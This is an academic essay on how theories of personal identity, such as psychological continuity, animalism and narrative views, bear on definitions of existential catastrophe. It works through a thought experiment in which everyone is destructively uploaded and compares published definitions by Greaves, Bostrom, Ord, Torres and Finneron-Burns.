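# How theories of personal identity change what counts as an existential catastrophe

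## Three accounts of what it takes for a person to survive

Personal identity is the branch of philosophy about what a person is and what it takes for a person to go on existing. It matters to the study of existential risk because some possible futures would change what human beings are made of. In one such future, machines scan the brains of all eight billion people alive, and the scan destroys the brains. Soon afterwards, eight billion minds wake up on computers, each remembering one of the lives that led up to the scan. If a teacher called Ana left soup on the stove that morning, one of these minds remembers doing so and worries about it.

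People can agree on every physical detail of this story and still disagree about whether anyone survived it. Parfit (1984), the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* shaped the modern debate, noticed the same split among readers of science fiction. In his example, a traveller steps into a booth on Earth, where a scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact copy out of new matter. Some readers think this is a fast way of travelling, while others think the traveller dies in the booth and somebody else, just like him, walks out on Mars. Both groups accept the same facts about the machinery but differ over what a person's continued existence involves.

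If Ana and everyone else died, the scan killed every human being, but if they all lived, it was closer to a mass emigration. Whether they survived therefore matters to whether the scan was an existential catastrophe, meaning the premature extinction of humanity or a permanent loss of most of its future value or potential. Published definitions differ on who "humanity" is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli observes that writers on AI risk rarely specify whom they mean by "humanity" or "us", and argues that how we conceive of these risks depends partly on what kind of thing we think we are.

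### Likeness, identity and two different questions

Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer resembles its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. Parfit calls exact likeness qualitative identity and being one and the same thing numerical identity. In ordinary speech, people use "the same" for both. "He hasn't been the same person since the accident" is a remark about one man, numerically the same throughout, whose character has changed. In Ana's case, everybody can grant that the mind on the computer is as much like her as a digital mind could be and still disagree about whether it is Ana or a second person.

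Evidence of who someone is also differs from what makes them that person. The memory of the soup is evidence that this mind is Ana, as a fingerprint is evidence of who committed a burglary. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry points out that being a certain person doesn't consist in having certain fingerprints, since a person could survive without fingers and somebody else could have matching prints. Memories are also weaker evidence here than usual, because the scanner would have produced them whether or not the resulting mind was Ana.

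Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, separates the question "What are we?" from the question "What does it take for us to persist?" Candidate answers to the first include biological organisms, brains, immaterial souls, bundles of thoughts, and material things that share all their matter with an organism without being organisms themselves. The second asks what would make something that exists at another time the same thing as one that exists now. An answer to one question constrains the answer to the other, because different kinds of thing persist in different ways.

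Olson objects that the debate is usually only about the persistence question. The psychological account answers that question and handles imaginary cases well, but it leaves almost entirely open what sort of thing could persist in the way it describes. Animalism looks like common sense as an answer to "What are we?", and it gets its bad reputation from the imaginary cases. Uploading stories nearly always take the form of persistence puzzles, so readers who first encounter the subject through them see the psychological account where it is strongest.

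### The psychological account

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century have favoured some version of the view that a person continues to exist wherever their psychology does. The view descends from the English philosopher John Locke, who imagined the consciousness of a prince moving into the body of a cobbler and judged that the person who woke up there would be the prince. Readers usually take Locke to mean that a person is the same as whoever had the experiences they can remember. This version leads to a contradiction. A student might pay a library fine, remember paying it as a middle-aged lawyer, and as an old woman remember her law career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student. This is impossible because identity is transitive: if A is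 B and B is C, then A is C.

Parfit repairs the view by including psychological connections other than memory. A direct connection holds between a memory and the original experience, between an intention and the later act that fulfils it, and when a belief, desire or character trait persists. Psychological connectedness is the holding of such connections, and it comes in degrees. There might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one, and one would not be enough to make them the same person. Parfit doubts that anybody could say precisely how many are enough, but he claims that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that holds, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. He calls this strong connectedness.

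Strong connectedness cannot be identity itself, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. Suppose that Ana has 10,000 psychological features and that each day she permanently loses one in a thousand of those she has left. From one day to the next she keeps 99.9 per cent of them, far more than half. After *n* days the surviving share of the original features is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below half before the end of the second year. After twenty years, about seven features remain. Strong connectedness therefore holds between each day and the next, but not between the first day and the last.

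Parfit avoids this problem by appealing to psychological continuity, which holds between two times when an overlapping chain of strong connectedness joins them, however weak the direct link between them. If one chain joins Ana at twenty to Ana at forty, and another joins Ana at forty to Ana at eighty, then together they join Ana at twenty to Ana at eighty. Continuity is therefore transitive, as long as all the links run in the same direction in time.

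The full Psychological Criterion has three conditions. Somebody today is the same person as somebody in the past if and only if

1. they are psychologically continuous,
2. the continuity has the right kind of cause, and
3. no different person is also psychologically continuous with that past person.

Personal identity, Parfit adds, just consists in facts of this sort.

Whether Ana survives depends on the condition about causes. Parfit motivates this condition with an example. Just before a climber falls and loses consciousness, his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what it was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory came from the conversation, so it isn't a memory of the experience. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the condition. On the Narrow version, continuity must have its normal cause,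 which includes the continued existence of the brain. On the Wide version, any reliable cause is enough, and on the Widest version, any cause at all. The copy on Mars is therefore the traveller on the Wide and Widest versions, but someone else on the Narrow one.

Parfit prefers the wider versions, and compares them to an artificial eye that gives a blind person visual experiences that depend reliably on the light from the objects in front of them. Even if the abnormal cause means that this isn't really seeing, he thinks it would be just as good. Not everyone who holds a psychological account agrees with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sydney Shoemaker as accepting that a person could move from one organism to another by a transfer of brain states, and Peter Unger as denying it. Psychological accounts therefore disagree about Ana. Her case also differs from Parfit's because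 his copy has an organic brain, whereas hers runs on a computer, and a computer can be psychologically continuous with someone only if it has a psychology.

Condition 3, the no-branching clause, is needed because information can be copied to more than one place. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir 2024) illustrates the problem with uploading. If a technician transfers Ana's psychology to one computer, the resulting mind meets all three conditions (on the wider reading of "cause") and is Ana. If the technician transfers it to two computers, the resulting minds cannot both be Ana, because they are two distinct minds. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is Ana and she has ceased to exist, even though the first computer is just as it was in the one-computer case.

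The older version of the puzzle uses halves of a brain, and surgeons do sometimes remove a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy. On the psychological account, a patient would survive if one hemisphere were destroyed and the other transplanted. If both were transplanted into different heads, the clause implies that the patient would die, even though one would expect saving more of the brain to improve the patient's chances. The American philosopher David Lewis avoided this result by saying that two people were there all along, sharing their earlier stages as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. That works only if people have temporal parts as roads have spatial ones, which many philosophers dispute.

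### Animalism

The biological account usually takes the form of animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, means literally that there is an animal in Ana's chair and that Ana and the animal are numerically one thing. He allows that gods or intelligent robots might be persons too, so an animalist can agree that the mind in the data centre is a person but deny that it is Ana.

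On this view, an organism is kept going by its life, meaning activities such as growth, metabolism and self-maintenance. In an essay for general readers, Olson argues that a bullet lodged in a man's shoulder is inside the animal but never becomes part of it, because the activities that make up the animal's life go on around the bullet without involving it. He says the same of a prosthetic arm, a steel hip or an electronic brain implant. Scanning and uploading would not move the animal either, since moving a material thing means moving some matter. Nobody could move a load of bricks to Australia by uploading it and having a colleague download it at the building site. The scan may kill the animal, but the animal or its remains would stay in the scanner.

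Most philosophers who reject animalism do so because of an imaginary operation. Surgeons take the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that handles most thought and memory, out of Ana's head and put it into Ben's, whose own cerebrum has been removed. The person who wakes up remembers Ana's life and is startled to see Ben's face in the mirror. She seems to be Ana. Yet the surgeons have only moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant, and the animal that lost its cerebrum to Ben is still lying there, perhaps still breathing. If Ana went with the cerebrum, she left that animal behind, which she could not have done if she were the animal.

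Olson grants that this is tempting but replies with his own argument, known as the thinking-animal or too-many-thinkers argument. It has three premises: there is a human animal sitting in your chair, that animal is thinking, and you are the only thinking being in the chair. It follows that you are the animal. The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise, and each one is hard to reject.

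Few people want to deny that there are human animals. Denying that they think means holding that a healthy organism with a working human brain has no more mental life than a tree. Shoemaker does deny that they think, arguing that anything with mental states must persist by psychological continuity and that organisms don't. The remaining option is to accept that there are two thinkers in the chair, a person and an animal, with the same thoughts. It is then hard to see how you could know which one you are. You may be confident that you are the person, who would go with the cerebrum in a transplant, but the animal has the same brain and the same reasons, so it would mistakenly be just as confident.

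Defenders of the psychological account have developed that last option in several ways. Harold Noonan proposes that the word "I" refers only to beings that persist by psychological continuity, so when the animal utters "I am a person", the sentence is about the person and is true. Parfit later suggested that a person is only a part of the human animal, namely whichever part strictly does the thinking. Olson (2015) replies that this is inconsistent with any psychological-continuity account, including Parfit's own. Others hold that an organism constitutes a person much as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue, so that the two are different things made of the same matter. Olson considers it misleading to say that we "are" animals in that sense, because it means that we are non-animals who share our matter with animals.

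Animalism also fits some ordinary beliefs that the psychological account has trouble with. Parents who see an ultrasound picture of a twelve-week-old foetus suppose that it shows someone who will be born and learn to talk, yet no adult is psychologically continuous with a foetus of that age. Relatives of a patient in a permanent vegetative state may think the patient's life has lost its value, but they don't usually think the patient has vanished and a different being is in the bed. And in every actual case where we say a person survived or died, an organism survived or died. Olson uses this to explain away the transplant intuition, arguing that psychological and biological continuity have always occurred together, so nobody has had to learn which one they were relying on to judge survival.

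Neither argument settles Ana's case on its own. Even if the transplant intuition is sound and Ana would go where her cerebrum went, it doesn't follow that she would go where a file went. Unger thinks that people persist by psychological continuity, yet he denies that they would survive a transfer of their brain states. The thinking-animal argument establishes at most that we are animals. To conclude that everyone in the scanners dies, one also needs the premise that human animals persist by their life processes and not by their psychology. Olson says that few people dispute this premise, but "new animalists" do. They hold that a transplant would pare the organism down to a brain and then give it new parts. Even on their view, though, the organism survives the transplant as a living brain, and no living brain is moved in the opening case.

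*The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence* defends a compromise in which a person persists if and only if they have psychological continuity, biological continuity, or both. On this view, the patient in the vegetative state and the patient whose cerebrum was moved both survive. Whether Ana survives depends again on which causes of psychological continuity count.

### The narrative account and the person-life view

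An amnesiac and a confused adolescent can both ask "Who am I?" and mean different things. The amnesiac is asking which past person they are and what makes them that person. This is the reidentification question, another name for the persistence question. The adolescent is asking the characterization question, about which beliefs, values, desires and actions are truly their own. The American philosopher Marya Schechtman builds a theory on this distinction in *The Constitution of Selves* (2018, first published in 1996). She thought other philosophers had focused on reidentification and neglected characterization.

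Schechtman's answer to the characterization question is that people make themselves who they are by organizing their experience "according to an implicit narrative" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*). The more naturally an action flows from what is central to a person's story, the more fully it belongs to them. The story is mostly a disposition, so nobody has to recite it, and most people never do.

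Because people can tell themselves all sorts of stories, Schechtman adds two constraints. Under the articulation constraint, the narrator must be able to explain parts of her story when needed, such as why she took a job, why she is angry with her brother, and how one led to the other. Someone who could never explain any of it would lack the kind of narrative that makes a self. The reality constraint requires the story to fit basic facts about the world and about what people are like. Small errors are allowed, but a man who sincerely believes he is Napoleon does not acquire Napoleon's past. Mackenzie (2010) argues that these constraints are too restrictive, partly on the evidence of how people with serious mental illness use stories to keep their lives coherent.

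Some passages in Schechtman's early work suggest that narrative could also answer the persistence question. Olson and Witt (2019) argue against this in *Narrative and persistence*. A child has no self-narrative before about four, and few adults remember anything from before the age of two. If a person's existence reached back only as far as their self-narrative, the toddler who learned to walk would have been somebody else. The period a self-narrative covers can also change. Olson and Witt imagine a boy whose first self-narrative, at four, goes back a year, and who as an adult develops one that goes back two. Taken at face value, the theory implies that he began to exist on two different dates. A theorist can avoid this by counting only the longest narrative, but the theory would still imply that the toddler was somebody else.

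Their objection to the reality constraint bears most directly on uploading. Suppose someone has a coherent, sincere and detailed story in which he is Shakespeare reincarnated. The constraint excludes the story only if people cannot be reincarnated, and whether they can is a question about persistence, which the theory was meant to explain. The same circularity arises for Ana. The mind in the data centre has a story that begins with her childhood and runs through the scan, and whether that story passes the constraint depends on whether a person can survive by scanning. Requiring the story to rest on genuine memories avoids the circularity, but then the answer depends on whether a scanner can transmit a genuine memory, which is Parfit's question about the right kind of cause.

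Schechtman has since conceded much of this. In *The Constitution of Selves, Locke and the Person Led View*, an interview with Marshall, she keeps something like the narrative account to explain why we hold people responsible for their past actions, but says it isn't viable as an account of our literal persistence, for the reasons animalists give. She explains persistence with the person-life view. On this view, a person is a being that leads a certain kind of life, lived within a culture, in which biological, psychological and social processes affect one another, and the person lasts as long as that life does.

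No single strand of such a life is indispensable. Schechtman borrows the model from a proposal about biological death, which treats circulation, respiration and brain function as a cluster and counts an organism as alive while enough of them work together. A woman with severe dementia has lost most of her psychological continuity, but her person life continues in a depleted state because her body persists, her family visits, and people who share a history with her still make decisions about her care. In a cerebrum transplant, the person life would follow the psychology and relationships rather than the body. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Staying Alive*, the book in which she set out the view, reports the same result. Schechtman denies that this makes survival a matter of decision. Practices of treating someone as the same person develop over time in response to facts, and a family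 cannot end a daughter's existence by disowning her. She does allow some variation at the margins, such as over exactly when a failing life ends. There seems to be room for wide variation over an upload, which keeps the psychology and perhaps the relationships but loses all the biology.

### The further-fact view

Imagine that surgeons replace half of Ana's brain with silicon circuits. It is natural to think that the person who wakes up will be either Ana or somebody else, with nothing in between. The further-fact view, which Parfit (1973) called the Simple View, accepts this and holds that personal identity is an all-or-nothing fact over and above bodily and psychological continuity. Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century and Richard Swinburne in the twentieth tied this fact to an indivisible soul, while others accept the fact without the soul. Parfit rejected both versions. He compared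 persons to a club that stops meeting and whose members, years later, start one with the same name and rules. If no rule of the club covers the case, "Is it the same club?" may have no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. Parfit thought "Will it be Ana?" could also have no answer, whereas on the further-fact view it always has one. That answer may be impossible to know, however, because continuity might be good evidence of survival without guaranteeing it. If Ana's brain were scanned and her mind run on a computer, someone could know everything about the scanner, the computer and the mind running on it and still not know whether Ana had survived.

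### What matters in survival

Philosophers use "what matters in survival" for the relation to a future person that justifies the special concern people normally have for their own futures. Suppose surgeons will put Ana's brain into Ben's head, and the person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless Ana or Ben pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? The natural answer is whichever of them will be that person. On that answer, identity is what matters. Parfit holds that what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, however it is caused and whether or not it amounts to identity.

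The definition allows combinations of views that may seem odd at first. For example, someone could agree with Olson that Ana died in the scanner, and with Parfit that the mind in the data centre gives her what she had reason to want from survival.

### Uploading, gradual enhancement and merger

Three kinds of transformation are difficult cases for these accounts. Uploading means copying the information in a brain to a computer that runs a mind like the original. It is destructive if the process destroys the brain, as Ana's did, and non-destructive if it leaves the brain intact, so that the original person remains alongside a second mind. Gradual enhancement means changing or replacing a person's capacities or brain parts in small steps over time. Weir describes the route many transhumanists expect, from implants that raise intelligence and medicines that lengthen life to replacing the whole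 nervous system with artificial components. Merger means joining two or more minds, human or artificial, into one mind or one tightly linked system.

For any of these technologies, we can ask whether it would work, whether the result would be conscious, and whether the result would be the person who went in. Weir keeps the three questions separate and, for the sake of argument, assumes that the answer to the first two is yes. The answers to the last two can differ. When Parfit's traveller uses a newer scanner that leaves his body in place, he can talk by video link to his copy on Mars. The copy is as conscious as anyone, but it is plainly somebody else, since the traveller is still on Earth and the copy feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. An individual can also survive without being conscious on the animalist view, which holds that a patient in a permanent vegetative state is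 the same individual as before, despite having no experiences.

If the eight billion machines have no experiences, Ana can't be one of them on any account that requires a conscious subject. Proof that they do have experiences would do much less to settle who they are. An animalist could accept that something in the data centre is really worrying about the soup, and still think that Ana died that morning.

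## Whose survival each definition of existential catastrophe requires

If the animalist is right, Ana and everybody else died in the scanner, but whether the scan was an existential catastrophe still depends on the definition. Under some published definitions, humanity has survived because eight billion minds continue in the data centre. Under others, the scan was a catastrophe however well those minds are doing.

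Under every definition, avoiding existential catastrophe requires that something survive or flourish. It might be the species *Homo sapiens*, intelligent life that began on Earth, "us", or simply a future with a lot of value. Writers use "humanity" for all of these, sometimes explaining which they mean a page or two later, so it helps to look for that explanation first.

Another question is whether the subject itself has to survive or whether something equally good could replace it. Some people who write about extinction care about the survival of humanity itself, while others would accept an equally good successor. Similarly, if a village bakery closes and a rival opens next door the same morning with equally good bread, the customers lose nothing they came for, but the family that ran the old bakery for a century has still lost it.

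What counts as the subject's end also matters. The death of its last member clearly counts, but some writers also include a permanent loss of its prospects or of the qualities that made it worth preserving. Two people can therefore agree that the subject is the human species and still disagree about whether it has met its end if a few hundred people survive in the ruins of civilization.

### The species, and what makes it special

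The simplest definitions are about the survival of the species. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge said on its website that an existential risk "threatens the existence of our entire species". Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, quoted this in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) as an example of the more common usage among writers on the subject. This definition requires the species to persist, and the species ends when its last member dies. The minds in the data centre have no cells, cannot breed with anyone and belong to no biological species, so under this definition the scan was an existential catastrophe, however happy they are.

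In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also define human extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. They treat it as one of three existential outcomes, alongside the irreversible collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human influence over civilization's direction. But they count extinction as existential only on the assumption that it would also eliminate humanity's prospects. They write that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would need to define continuity and revise the classification. By their definition, the scan made humanity extinct, but it remains open whether that was an existential catastrophe.

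In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with a definition based on the human species and revises it in steps. Her Candidate Definition 1.1 counts an event as an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. One fault is that this ignores timing. Humanity must go extinct some day because the universe will eventually run down. If humanity had lasted as long as physics allows, its end would hardly be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so only premature extinction should count.

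The other fault concerns whose survival the definition requires. Greaves thinks that human extinction would be a greater loss than the extinction of another species because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and because only they have the intelligence to develop technologies that greatly raise living standards and might let them settle other planets. If our descendants evolved into a new species, or if enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligence or even a rival animal species replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as these successors were also intelligent and sentient.

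She considers making the subject intelligent and sentient life on Earth, but rejects "on Earth". If people had moved to Mars and were thriving there, an empty Earth would not in itself be a loss of the relevant kind. But the existence of an unrelated alien civilization should not make our own extinction any less catastrophic. She arrives at Candidate Definition 1.2, the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

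With this change, succession is enough, and neither humans nor their descendants have to survive. If the minds in the data centre have experiences, intelligent and sentient life from Earth continues, so the scan was not an existential catastrophe. The scan was a catastrophe of this kind if those minds have no experiences and nothing else takes humanity's place. We can judge which case holds without knowing whether one of the minds is Ana.

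### Bostrom, Ord and lost potential

Definition 1.2 still misses outcomes that are about as bad as extinction but leave somebody alive. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), had already included them. It defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2013 Bostrom reworded the second part as the destruction of that life's "potential for desirable future development". Under either wording, Earth-originating intelligent life can suffer an existential catastrophe and still survive.

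Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four classes:

- In a bang, a relatively sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth.
- In a crunch, human life continues but permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly all of what we value.

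Bostrom's crunch differs most from a species definition. He would count it as an existential disaster if something permanently stopped humans from becoming posthuman, even if biological human beings went on for a million years.

One of Bostrom's "shrieks" is a world in which a single upload makes itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and then prevents other people from uploading, so that the future reflects one selfish mind's preferences. The outcome is bad because the upload is selfish and shuts everyone else out, and nothing in the example counts against uploading itself. He writes that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's "memories, skills, values, and consciousness". He doesn't say that it would preserve the person, and his definition doesn't require it to. In 2013 he wrote that a change which took us outside the biological species need not be a catastrophe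 in any sense, and might even be very desirable.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He has no separate clause for extinction because extinction would destroy that potential. Ord uses "humanity" to mean more than our species. He speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, but he wants the word to cover any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The mind in Ana's case is presumably a moral agent, so it belongs to Ord's humanity whether it is Ana in a new form or somebody new.

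Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, and for most purposes they are, but they could differ in unusual cases. Suppose that machines replaced us and were highly intelligent but no more responsive to moral reasons than a chess program. They might count as intelligent life from Earth under a literal reading of Bostrom's first clause, in which case only his second clause would make the outcome an existential catastrophe. They would not count as part of humanity under Ord's clause. A thoughtful species that evolved on Earth without our help would also be "Earth-originating", but we would not have given rise to it.

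A definition of existential catastrophe could leave out humanity altogether. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe. Its author doubts that this wording works, partly because if a flourishing alien civilization existed in another galaxy, the universe could keep most of its potential after everyone on Earth had died.

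### Value and expected value

Greaves also defines existential catastrophe in terms of value rather than survival, but she ties that value to humanity. Under her Candidate Definition 3.1, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes humanity's effects on animals and other beings, but not the pleasures of aliens who never meet us. The measure assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny this, for instance because they give great priority to preventing suffering or because of what humans do to other species, and Greaves grants that they would need a different benchmark.

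Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who is born later, and a century afterwards one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship. Definition 3.1 uses actual value, so it counts helping the stranger as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though perhaps acceptable. Candidate Definition 4.1 avoids this result by using expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, so helping the stranger did not lower the expected value of the future.

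Greaves next has to explain what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss of expected value. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make its rule permanent, and the public finds out years later. If we simply update on the news, expected value collapses on the day of the discovery, so the discovery looks like the catastrophe. Greaves would rather treat it as evidence of a catastrophe that had already happened. She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which means working out how things would go if the event occurred, counting only what the event would cause. The discovery then doesn't count as the catastrophe, because it doesn't cause the takeover.

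In symbols, let E[V] be the expected value of the future on the evaluator's evidence, E_C[V] the expected value after imaging on event C, and E_X[V] the expected value after imaging on immediate, painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α(E[V] − E_X[V]),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 would also be reasonable. Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. Without that condition, a sadist who created an astronomical number of tortured people this century could cause an existential catastrophe even if everything returned to normal afterwards, and the cases that worry people in practice are not like that.

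To apply this to the scan with invented numbers, suppose that the value after extinction is 0 and the present expected value is 100. Suppose also that the uploads' future would be worth 100 if they were conscious and nothing if they weren't. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that they are conscious, scanning everyone reduces the expected value by 30 per cent, which is not an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 per cent. If it is 30 per cent likely, the loss is 70 per cent, which is a catastrophe when α is 50 per cent but not when it is 90. Ana's survival affects the calculation only if the evaluator includes it in V.

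The successors don't even have to be valuable themselves. In a footnote, Greaves imagines that AI without any experiences takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates large numbers of other beings with very good lives. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe.

She also argues that definitions in terms of potential, once made clear, come down to expected value, because two other readings of "potential" fail. If potential meant the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave it intact. If it meant the expected value of the future assuming humanity acts as well as it can, one would have to ignore the dictatorships and blunders that people worry about.

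### Survival with autonomy

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) return to survival but require more than a living population. They define "existential risk" as the risk that humanity doesn't survive over a period of a few thousand years. Humanity fails to survive if human life disappears, if the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. Losing political power to AI doesn't count if people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, that comfortable but powerless society could be an existential catastrophe if the loss of influence were permanent.

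None of this settles what happened to Ana's world, because "human life" could mean the lives of human organisms or the lives of beings with human minds. A reader could describe the data centre as eight billion AI systems that have replaced humanity under the first meaning, or as eight billion people with plenty of autonomy under the second. The definition applies under either meaning to futures in which AI kills or subjugates ordinary human beings.

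Replying to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their definition left out a future in which human welfare stays low for a long time. They see deciding what the definition should cover as conceptual engineering, which means shaping a concept to suit a purpose instead of looking for its one correct meaning. That seems reasonable, but anyone using their concept to judge mass uploading would first have to decide whether an upload is human.

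### Torres's types of extinction

Much of the confusion comes from the word "extinction", and Torres's later work separates several meanings of it. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, whether or not it leaves successors. Final extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* leaves successors that lack something one thinks they ought to have, such as consciousness.

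An asteroid that killed everyone tomorrow would cause both terminal and final extinction. The scan caused terminal extinction but not final extinction, if the minds in the data centre count as successors. Whether it also caused normative extinction depends on what one thinks successors should be like. Most people would find unconscious uploads unacceptable as successors, and someone who thought that successors should have living bodies would find conscious uploads unacceptable too.

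Two promises to prevent human extinction can therefore mean very different things. A company that makes this promise may mean only that it will prevent final extinction, and it could keep that promise even if no human bodies existed.

### Finneron-Burns on what humanity is

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, examines how people use that word, starting from its dictionary meaning of all living human beings. She then describes cases in which human beings are still alive but humanity seems to be over. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason, which ends complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

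These cases suggest to her that humanity is more than a collection of human bodies. She finds the same idea in the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines generations following one another without knowing that anyone lived before them. Frick says the species would survive this, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would not.

But one can also say that humanity survives in Hell on Earth and has lost nearly everything that made its survival worth wanting. Finneron-Burns raises this possibility when she asks whether Frick regards flourishing as part of what humanity is or only as what gives humanity its value, and she finds his answer unclear. Bostrom's definition includes lost potential, so he can call all three of her cases existential catastrophes without saying that humanity has ended. Saying that humanity survives also avoids an awkward result. If flourishing is part of what humanity is,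 then humanity stops existing when the tyrant takes over and exists again if a revolution succeeds, although the same people are alive throughout.

In her fourth case, all human beings upload their minds to machines, which go on making discoveries, creating culture and enjoying good lives. If humanity consists of reason, achievement and flourishing, it has survived without any humans. Finneron-Burns points out that this view can lead to conclusions like that of the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction to free up resources for them.

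She thinks many people will reply that they want flourishing in human bodies, and that they must then explain why the bodies matter. Her own explanation borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species makes the discoveries, but it can still matter to us that humans make them, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. This definition requires both parts, so humanity ends in all four cases. Intelligent life continuing without humans would then be no better than humans simply going extinct.

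Sauchelli objects that Finneron-Burns leaves our kinship with human bodies unexplained. This matters because kinship could depend on several things. Ana's sister may feel closer to the mind that remembers their childhood than to a stranger with a human body. If kinship depends on shared memories and affection, it could extend to uploads. Basing it on biology would exclude them, but would leave unexplained why biology matters. Finneron-Burns could answer that some attachments don't rest on further reasons, as the family's attachment to its bakery may not. That answer would defend people who feel the attachment but give others no reason to share it.

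### One future, ten verdicts

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose the last *Homo sapiens* entered a scanner centuries ago. Nobody now has a human body, but billions of conscious uploads live long, free and happy lives, with art, science, friendship and a sense of right and wrong.

| Definition | What has to continue | Verdict on the uploads' future |
|---|---|---|
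| Greaves, 1.1 | The human species | Existential catastrophe |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Living *Homo sapiens*, civilization and human influence | Human extinction; whether it is existential depends on whether successors can continue humanity's prospects |
| Torres, terminal extinction | *Homo sapiens* | Extinction |
| Torres, final extinction | *Homo sapiens* or successors | No extinction |
| Torres, normative extinction | Successors with the right qualities | Left to a theory of value |
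| Greaves, 1.2 | Intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No existential catastrophe |
| Bostrom (2002 and 2013) and Ord | Intelligent life from Earth (Bostrom) or moral agents (Ord), with their potential | No extinction; whether potential was lost is left to a theory of value |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Human life, with numbers and autonomy | Undecided until someone says whether uploads are human |
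| Greaves, 3.1 and expected value | Most of the value, or expected value, of humanity's future | Left to a theory of value |
| Finneron-Burns | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Humanity has ended |

Bostrom and Ord would very probably approve of this future because of their values, not because of the wording of their definitions alone. Someone who thought that nothing disembodied could be truly desirable could accept Bostrom's 2013 definition word for word and still call this future a shriek.

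### Do the definitions assume an account of identity?

Species definitions exclude uploads, as animalism does, but they don't assume animalism. Suppose that the psychological account is right and Ana is now running on a computer. She used to be a member of *Homo sapiens* and no longer is, much as a graduate used to be a student. If everyone has been uploaded, the species is extinct although nobody has died, whereas on animalism everybody has died too. A species definition counts both cases as an existential catastrophe because it requires the species to survive.

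Finneron-Burns's definition doesn't assume an account of identity either. Someone could believe that Ana survived the scan and still hold that humanity needs bodies and so no longer exists. Greaves's definition 1.2 is neutral for a different reason, since it requires only that some intelligent, sentient being exist, whoever it is.

The suspicion is better founded when the subject is "us". If "we must survive" means that humanity must continue in some form, an entirely new population could meet the requirement. If it means that the people now alive must go on living, nobody can apply it to the scan without deciding whether Ana survived.

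Value definitions can depend on an account of identity through what they count as valuable, even though their wording contains none. Bostrom observed in 2002 that many people very much want not to die, and that one might therefore think a desirable posthuman world should contain as many as possible of those now alive. If so, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster, unless life extension or the freezing of bodies had saved most people in the meantime. He left open whether "desirable" should give this special place to people now alive. If it should, the same reasoning applies to uploading, which would fulfil people's wish not to die only if the scan moves them into the posthuman world rather than killing them.

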